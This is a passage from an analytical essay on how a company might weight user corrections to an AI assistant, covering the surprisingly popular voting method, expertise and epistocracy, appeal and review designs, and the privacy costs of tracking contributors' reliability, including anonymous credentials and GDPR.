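A company can sometimes learn from the crowd itself that the majority is wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking people for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. The company then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the crowd predicted.

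Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know about Harrisburg realise that many others don't, so they also expect a lot of yes votes. According to RetailWire, about a third of a group of MIT students answered no, compared with a predicted 23%, so the correct answer was more popular than expected.

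Prelec and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of this question and of another, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, two-thirds of people say yes to each question. The people who say yes to Philadelphia believe there is a two-thirds chance that they are right. If they are right, they expect 95% of people to say yes, and if they are wrong, they expect 67%. Their prediction is the average of these figures, weighted by their belief:

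⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 67% = 86%

The table gives the results of the same calculation for everyone in the model.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
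| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions but the correct answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right, however it weighted them. The predictions provide the missing information, and the company needs no credentials or track records to use them.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which they also recorded confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

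The art experiment shows how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000. A majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the support needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

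These tests favoured the method by including many questions that mislead people. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, and the researchers chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. If the majority is usually right about the corrections a company receives, the method will have fewer errors to fix.

It has also done less well at predicting events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with a majority vote on American football games, the 2018 midterm elections and basketball games. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

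| Group | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, high scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections, high scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did slightly better among people who had shown they knew the subject, and clearly worse among people who only claimed to. Its largest gain, among high scorers on the political test, was three or four races out of 110. A company that wanted these gains would still need check questions to find the knowledgeable users.

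The method fails if too few people have the relevant evidence. In January 1983, hardly anyone outside Marshall and Warren's circle had seen their results, so a poll of gastroenterologists could not have revealed them. Small errors in people's predictions also matter more when few people support a claim. If 3% of users believe the Earth is flat and users predict on average that 2% do, the method selects the flat Earth.

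Users can also manipulate the method by predicting very little support for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, but the company would have to run that system too, and people might try to game it. Polling language models instead of users doesn't look promising either. Ai and colleagues prove that, if the models err independently, the true answer's average lead is no larger under this method than under a majority vote.

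For corrections, the method may be more useful for choosing what to review than for deciding which answer is right. Prelec told PsyPost that, very roughly, "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". A company could ask users who send a correction how many others would agree, then first review well-supported corrections from people who expected little agreement. Expecting to be in the minority isn't enough on its own, because most people with eccentric beliefs also know they are outnumbered.

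### Does knowing more justify more influence?

Philosophers have long argued over whether people who know more should have more votes. In 1859, John Stuart Mill suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a member of a learned profession should have five or six. He later added that educated voters must never be able to outvote everyone else combined, and that anyone, however poor, should be able to earn extra votes by proving their ability. His conditions resemble a cap on weights and check questions open to all users.

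Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that voters impose their choices on other people, who have a right to competent decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury.

David Estlund, the best-known critic of this view, accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He argues that authority over people needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise enough to deserve extra power.

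He also objects that people with the qualifications are not a random sample of the public. Educated voters may share biases linked to their class, race or background, and these could do more harm than their education does good. It may be impossible to identify all of these biases and correct for them.

Estlund's objection about authority has much less force against weighting factual corrections. A pharmacist whose corrections count for more doesn't rule anyone, and patients who want the right dose have no reason to insist on an equal vote about what it is. If equal weights led to more wrong doses, Brennan's appeal to the people who bear the consequences would favour unequal weights.

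The objection regains its force when a correction concerns values. A doctor may know better than a patient how long a treatment will prolong life, but not whether the extra time is worth having. The objection also matters more if people can't avoid the assistant, for instance because a hospital uses it to decide who gets an appointment. Patients there could reasonably ask who chose the trusted users and why.

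The objection about who holds the qualifications applies directly to factual corrections, because it is about accuracy. Suppose most of a company's verified doctors work in large city hospitals. They may share mistaken assumptions about what a rural clinic stocks or how far its patients must travel. The company has an advantage over a government here, because it can compare the doctors' accuracy on check questions about rural and urban care. But it can find only the biases it thinks to test for, and only where it has verified answers.

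### Experience without a credential

Some people who could correct experts' assumptions have no qualifications in the subject. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. Officials expected this to last about three weeks, partly because scientists had relied on what they knew about caesium in lowland clay. Plants kept absorbing caesium from the hills' acidic, peaty soil, and the last restrictions in Britain ended only in 2012.

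The farmers told the sociologist Brian Wynne in interviews about an experiment in which scientists kept sheep in fenced plots to test a treatment for contaminated ground. The farmers had no expertise in radioactivity, but they knew a great deal about sheep and had warned that animals used to open hillsides would lose condition in a small enclosure. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

Local knowledge can deserve a high weight on a narrow question. Suppose an assistant says that a clinic is open on Saturdays, and a resident who has just tried the door says it isn't. If such residents report half of the closures they find, and wrongly report one in a hundred clinics that are open, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 50 and a log-odds weight of 3.91, compared with 2.20 for a user who is right 90% of the time. The resident's weight on other subjects doesn't matter. But anyone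 can claim to have tried the door, so the company should still call the clinic or wait for a second, independent report.

Patients know things about their illness that their doctors can't observe, but they don't always know the cause. A patient can reliably report feeling dizzy after taking a drug, but "the drug made me dizzy" is an inference. If 10% of people feel dizzy in any given week, 100 reports from 1,000 patients are no evidence against the drug. Two hundred would be a good reason to investigate, unless people who felt dizzy were more likely to write in. A company could record such reports as observations and have a specialist look for patterns, instead of accepting or rejecting each one as a claim about side effects.

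Marshall's experiment on himself supported a narrower claim than the one he wanted to prove. In 1984, frustrated by failed attempts to infect animals, he swallowed a culture of the bacterium. A biopsy ten days later showed severe gastritis. Van Der Weyden and colleagues report that he had also had a biopsy beforehand, which allowed a comparison. The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium could inflame one person's stomach, but he did not develop an ulcer.

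### Ways to give dissent a hearing

The most direct approach is to judge the evidence a user supplies without showing the reviewer who sent it. This would have helped the Cumbrian farmers, because a livestock specialist could have assessed their objection without knowing their qualifications. But it takes a lot of work and favours people who know how to find and present evidence.

A company may want AI models to do this work, but several models that agree provide less evidence than they seem to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts n equally correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

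n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n at 10 and the correlation ρ at 0.21, the result is about 3.5, which matches the estimate by Hossain and colleagues. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise it to 5. The more accurate frontier models they evaluated made errors that were even more strongly correlated, including across models from different companies.

AI judges may also share the prevailing view a dissenter challenges. A panel of models trained on the textbooks of 1982 would probably have rejected Marshall's claim unanimously. The company can reduce this problem by asking narrower questions. It could ask whether the attached study found bacteria in ulcer patients and whether the study could distinguish cause from effect, rather than whether bacteria cause ulcers.

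The company can also keep rival answers in the assistant's memory, each with its supporting evidence, and reconsider an answer that lost the vote if new evidence arrives, even if the winning side's weights have grown since. This suits open disputes and early findings like Marshall's. It is dangerous for drug doses, because a patient who sees both 5 mg and 50 mg may choose the wrong one. While such a dispute is under review, the assistant should give neither figure and refer the patient to the label or a pharmacist.

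Rival answers also need to meet a minimum standard of support. Without one, the assistant would have to mention antibiotics as a possible cure whenever someone asked about colds. The company could require at least one source or observation that a reviewer has checked, and remove the rival answer if better evidence refutes it. The number of supporters isn't a good standard, because an organised group can supply as many as it needs.

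Reviewers may never see a well-supported correction from a low-weight user. Earlier sections recommended concentrating review on corrections near the acceptance threshold, and this user's correction may never get that close. A company can reserve some review time for low-weight users. Suppose they send 5,000 corrections a month, of which 100 are right, and the company reserves 40 reviews for them. Suppose also that 500 of the corrections cite a source and 50 of those are right. The table compares three ways of using the 40 reviews.

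| How the company chooses 40 corrections | True corrections found per month |
|---|---|
| At random from all 5,000 | 0.8 |
| At random from the 500 with a source | 4 |
| 30 with a source and 10 without | 3.1 |

These figures are invented, but they show why asking for support is worthwhile. Choosing only corrections with a source finds the most true ones but ignores the other 50, which came from people who cited nothing. The mixed method finds slightly fewer, but it lets the company estimate over time how often people without sources are right. The reviews also let low-weight users build a track record, which they might otherwise never have the chance to do.

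Appeals let users say that a reviewer made a mistake. Marshall benefited from something similar in 1984, when he and Warren sent their full study to *The Lancet*. Van Der Weyden and colleagues report that the editor, Ian Munro, could not find reviewers who agreed that it was important. Munro wrote to Marshall that he thought the journal should publish it anyway and that he was still looking for reviewers who agreed. The paper appeared in June, about five months after they submitted it.

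Munro's persistence was good for medicine, but an editor who keeps looking for favourable reviewers could publish nonsense the same way. A company would do better to send an appeal to one new reviewer who uses different sources and doesn't know the first verdict. It could allow one appeal for each correction, and another only if the user has new evidence, so that persistent people don't take up all the reviewers' time.

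Appeals help only people who know that the company has rejected their correction and why. Reserved reviews don't require this knowledge, so they can also help a patient who sends one correction and never returns. To offer appeals, a company has to tell users what it decided, which it can't do if it has separated their feedback from their accounts.

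## The privacy cost of knowing who is reliable

To weight a user's corrections, a company has to keep information about that user, and each ground for trust requires a different kind.

| Ground for trust | What the company has to keep | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Proof of identity and licence details | The user's name and profession |
| Track record | The user's corrections, linked together, with their results | Years of questions, interests and mistakes |
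| Reputation | Who voted for whom | Friends, allies and political leanings |
| Domain-specific trust | A score for each subject | What the user knows well, and perhaps why |

A user's track record may be the most revealing of these. A user with no medical training who is nearly always right about HIV drugs, but about no other medicine, may well be taking them. A company can delete identity documents once it has checked them and keep only the result, but it has to keep a track record so that it can add each new correction.

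### How a score identifies someone

Removing user IDs from feedback protects users much less if detailed scores stay attached. Suppose a company keeps each user's profession (one of 50), region (one of 100) and scores in three subjects, each in ten bands. That makes 50 × 100 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 5 million, possible combinations, of which a million users can fill at most a fifth. The table shows how many users would share a combination if every combination were equally likely.

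| What the company attaches to a correction | Combinations | Average users in each | Users who are alone in theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, region, three scores in ten bands | 5,000,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Profession, region, three scores in three bands | 135,000 | 7.4 | 0.06% |
| Profession, three scores in three bands | 1,350 | 741 | almost none |
| One overall weight in three bands | 3 | 333,333 | almost none |

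Real users are spread unevenly, so a nurse with an average score in a large city would match other users even in the first row, while a toxicologist on a small island might be the only match in the second. Still, sorting users into a few broad classes, as an earlier section recommended, also protects their privacy.

When only one user has a particular combination of attributes, anyone who has the data can group that user's corrections together, almost as if the ID were still there. The combination doesn't itself reveal the user's name, but the text of the corrections may.

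Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well language models can work out who wrote something. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised what each user had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

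These users had not been hiding, so they were probably easier to find than most. A second test used data closer to an assistant's logs. Anthropic had published interviews, with some identifying details removed, in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of those names to be right but could not confirm them.

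Users were much easier to identify when there was more text to compare. In a third test, the researchers split each Reddit user's discussions of films into two profiles and tried to match them, using only the films and the user's opinions of them. With settings at which nine in ten guesses were right, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. One correction to a drug dose reveals little about the user, but 200 linked corrections, stored with the conversations around them, could reveal a great deal.

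The central conflict is that a track record requires linking a person's corrections, but a person isn't anonymous if others can link those corrections. The available compromises differ in who links them.

### Hiding authors from other users

Meta screens contributors to its version of Community Notes but doesn't put their names on the notes. Under the rules on its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, contributors must be over 18, have an account in good standing that is more than six months old, and have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta says it wants contributors to feel comfortable and wants other people to rate notes on their content, "not on who wrote them".

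Meta holds the linked history and uses it to find raters who normally disagree. Other users see only the note and its source. An AI company could easily copy this arrangement for the people who review corrections. It would protect a nurse's privacy from her colleagues, but not from the company's staff, a hacker who steals the database, or a court that orders the company to hand it over.

Meta says it may later give contributors a profile with a unique display name and a record of their past notes. Other contributors could then see how reliable someone had been, but they would also have a linked collection of that person's writing, which Lermen and colleagues' methods require.

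### Proving a licence without giving a name

With an anonymous credential, a user can prove to the company that they hold a licence without identifying themselves. For a pharmacist, it could work like this:

1. Her phone creates a secret number that it never shows to anyone.
2. The licensing board checks her identity and licence in the usual way. It then signs a digital statement that says "pharmacist", gives an expiry date, and contains the secret number in a locked form that the board can't read.
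3. When she corrects a dose, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a claim is true without revealing anything else. It proves that she has a statement signed by the board, that the statement says "pharmacist" and has not expired, and that she knows the secret inside it. The phone sends neither the statement nor the signature.
4. The company checks the proof with the board's public key. The phone makes a new proof each time, so the company can't match two of them, even with the board's help.

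Without a further safeguard, one pharmacist could vote a hundred times on the same dose. To prevent this, her phone can combine her secret number with the question to produce a code. She always gets the same code for the same question, so the company can reject a second vote. Her codes for different questions look unrelated.

The proof hides a user only among the people who could have made it. Suppose two pharmacists in a rural region use the assistant. If one proves that she is "a pharmacist in this region", the company has narrowed the author down to two people, and the other pharmacist knows who it was because it wasn't her. The first could prove only that she is a licensed clinician somewhere in the country, but the company would then have to give her the same starting weight as a podiatrist. Rare expertise is often the most useful kind, but few people share it, so no cryptography can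 give someone who proves it a large group to hide in.

Anonymity also makes it harder to notice that someone has lent their credential to a friend. If the board withdraws a licence, the company needs a way to find out, such as credentials that expire quickly or proof that the licence is not on a list of cancelled ones.

### The European identity wallet

The European Union's planned identity wallet could put verified credentials on many people's phones. On its *European Digital Identity* page, the European Commission promises that member states will offer wallets to every citizen, resident and business by the end of 2026, and that users will share "only what is necessary". According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), a summary of the law, the credentials can prove facts such as a professional qualification. A user could also prove they are over 18 without revealing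 their date of birth. Using the wallet is voluntary, and certain private companies must accept it from 24 December 2027.

Most countries will miss their own deadline of 24 December 2026. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they were ready to launch. Six other countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would be late. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that by early December a Latvian official said practically no country would be on time.

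The early wallets will also do less. Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet* says the first public version there will hold digital identity documents, including a driving licence, and verify ages, but it doesn't list professional licences. The Commission's dashboard doesn't yet show any national wallet as certified, and an industry expert quoted in Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* thinks meeting all the formal requirements could take until late 2027. A company that has customers in the EU but isn't registered in a member state can't sign up to receive credentials.

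Sharing only one fact protects privacy less than an anonymous credential does. If a phone presents the same signed statement each time, the company can recognise the user by the signature, just as it could by a username. An AI company that wanted to use the wallet for anonymous corrections would need to check how each country's version handles repeated signatures.

### Carrying a score between pseudonyms

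Unlike a licence, a reputation changes from one correction to the next. *Signatures of Reputation* (Bethencourt, Shi and Song, 2010) shows how people can earn a reputation while posting under a different pseudonym every time.

Each user registers with an authority, which issues one secret credential per person. The user attaches a new one-time pseudonym to every post. People who like the post send votes to that pseudonym, and each vote hides the voter's identity even from the person who receives it. The user's device collects the votes sent to all of the user's old pseudonyms. When the user next posts, the device attaches a proof that it holds votes from, say, 50 different people. Readers learn the number but not which earlier posts earned the votes.

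An exact vote count could identify the user, because perhaps only one person has 847 votes. Bethencourt and colleagues therefore let users prove that they have at least a certain number, and suggest rounding the count down to a power of two. A user with 847 votes would claim at least 512.

Their system has two serious limits for a company that weights corrections. It can't record negative votes, since users could leave them out of the proof, so someone who was right 50 times and wrong 500 times would look the same as someone who was right 50 times and never wrong. Users also have to trust the authority with their privacy, and a dishonest authority could register imaginary people to vote for its friends.

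Zhai, Wolinsky and colleagues (2016), in *AnonRep*, made negative votes possible by moving the scores to a group of servers, each run by a different organisation. The servers keep a list of users' permanent identities beside their encrypted scores, and work in rounds:

1. Each server in turn disguises the identities, removes one layer of encryption from the scores, and shuffles the list.
2. After the last server, the scores are readable, but a one-time pseudonym stands beside each. Only the user can tell which is theirs.
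3. Users post under these pseudonyms and vote on each other's posts. A special signature shows that a vote came from some member of the group and exposes anyone who votes twice on one post.
4. The servers raise or lower the scores, then reverse the first step to return the encrypted scores to the permanent identities.

Nobody can connect a pseudonym to a person unless all the servers collude, so one honest server is enough to protect users. In tests with 10,000 users, each server computed for about a minute per round, and a user's device took less than ten seconds to prepare a vote. With 100,000 users, each server took about 15 minutes. Dividing the users into groups of 5,000 cut this to 50 seconds, but each user was then hidden among 5,000 people instead of 100,000. The tests used hardware from ten years ago.

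A round might last a few hours or a day. Rounds this short suit votes better than verified answers, because a company may not learn whether a correction was right until months after the round has ended and the pseudonym has disappeared.

Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *zk-promises*. The user's own device holds the score, and each post gives the company a ticket that it can use later to change the score or ban the user. Before the next post, the device must prove that it has recently checked for used tickets and applied them, so users can't avoid a bad result by ignoring it. The paper's example is anonymous editing on Wikipedia. The record holds several scores, such as one for spam and one for quality, and the device proves that a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold. An AI company could store a score for each subject in the same way. Checking a proof takes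 the server less than 4 milliseconds, and the user's device needs less than a second in realistic conditions.

So the computing required is now fairly small. The larger drawback is that the company has fewer ways to respond to abuse and mistakes. If a trusted contributor turns out to be another Jia Tan, the company can use a ticket to ban the account, but it can't find and delete that person's other corrections. It also can't see that the same 20 people always vote together. If a check question turns out to have had the wrong answer, the company can't recalculate past weights unless it has kept the tickets for every affected vote. Registration still has to limit each person to one account.

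Neither system disguises what people write. Zhai and colleagues noted in 2016 that software could link messages by their style, but considered this uncertain, especially for short texts. Lermen and colleagues' results make this weakness more serious. A company could reduce the risk by keeping only a model's rewording of the disputed claim and its source.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers users' reliability scores quite directly. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, and lists "reliability" as an example. Replacing a user's name with a code doesn't exempt the score if the company can still link the code to the name. The rules are stricter for data that reveals someone's health, which could include the scores of a user who knows a lot about HIV drugs.

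Users have a right of access, so they can ask for a copy of their personal data and an explanation of why the company holds it and for how long. The copy would normally include the weight given to their corrections and the record behind it. The company may be reluctant to tell users which questions were check questions, because they could pass the answers on to others. The regulation lets it protect other people's rights, including trade secrets, but it can't refuse all information on those grounds.

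Users can also have inaccurate data corrected. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he couldn't use the right of correction to change wrong answers. He could have used it if the examiners had mixed up his answers with another candidate's. By analogy, a user can't demand that the company count a wrong dose as right. But if the company's own "verified answer" was wrong, its record that the user made a mistake is arguably inaccurate. For example, a doctor marked wrong for saying that bacteria cause ulcers, before this was accepted, would have had a reasonable claim to a correction.

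If a company justifies profiling by its legitimate interests, users can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. With some exceptions, users can also refuse fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Giving a user's correction little weight probably isn't significant enough to count, but it might be if the company based users' pay on those weights or shared their scores with employers.

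A company that can no longer tell whose data is whose generally doesn't have to re-identify people to answer their requests. Removing IDs from feedback therefore protects users but also keeps them from inspecting or challenging what the company concluded about them. Storing the score on the user's own device avoids this problem because the user can look at it.

### Who stops sending corrections

Some people will not correct an assistant if the correction is tied to their name. *ShadowBlock* (2025), a paper on banning abusive users without identifying them, warns that linking online speech to real identities may discourage people from speaking, but doesn't test this. The size of the effect on corrections to AI models is unknown. The people deterred would probably include an engineer who knows that her employer's safety figures are wrong, a patient whose correction would reveal a stigmatised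 illness, and a junior doctor who disagrees with the consultants who write his references.

A company that starts checking names might barely notice the loss of insiders. Suppose it receives 1,000 corrections a month, 900 from ordinary users who are right 70% of the time and 100 from insiders who are right 90% of the time. If it loses 5% of the ordinary corrections and 80% of the insiders' after it starts checking, the total falls by only an eighth, to 875, and average accuracy falls from 72% to about 70%. But the number of accurate corrections from insiders falls from 90 a month to 18, and these may concern errors that nobody else can see.

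Others would stay but become more careful. They might use their main account for harmless subjects and a new one, whose corrections carry no weight, for anything sensitive. The company would then have its longest track records on the subjects people feel safest discussing.

The company could let users choose whether to attach their track record to each correction. Corrections sent without one would have no weight, so the company would have to judge them on their evidence, using some of the review time it reserves for low-weight users. The engineer could then send the test report that contradicts her employer's figures without building a history that points to her, though she would have to make sure the report itself didn't identify her.
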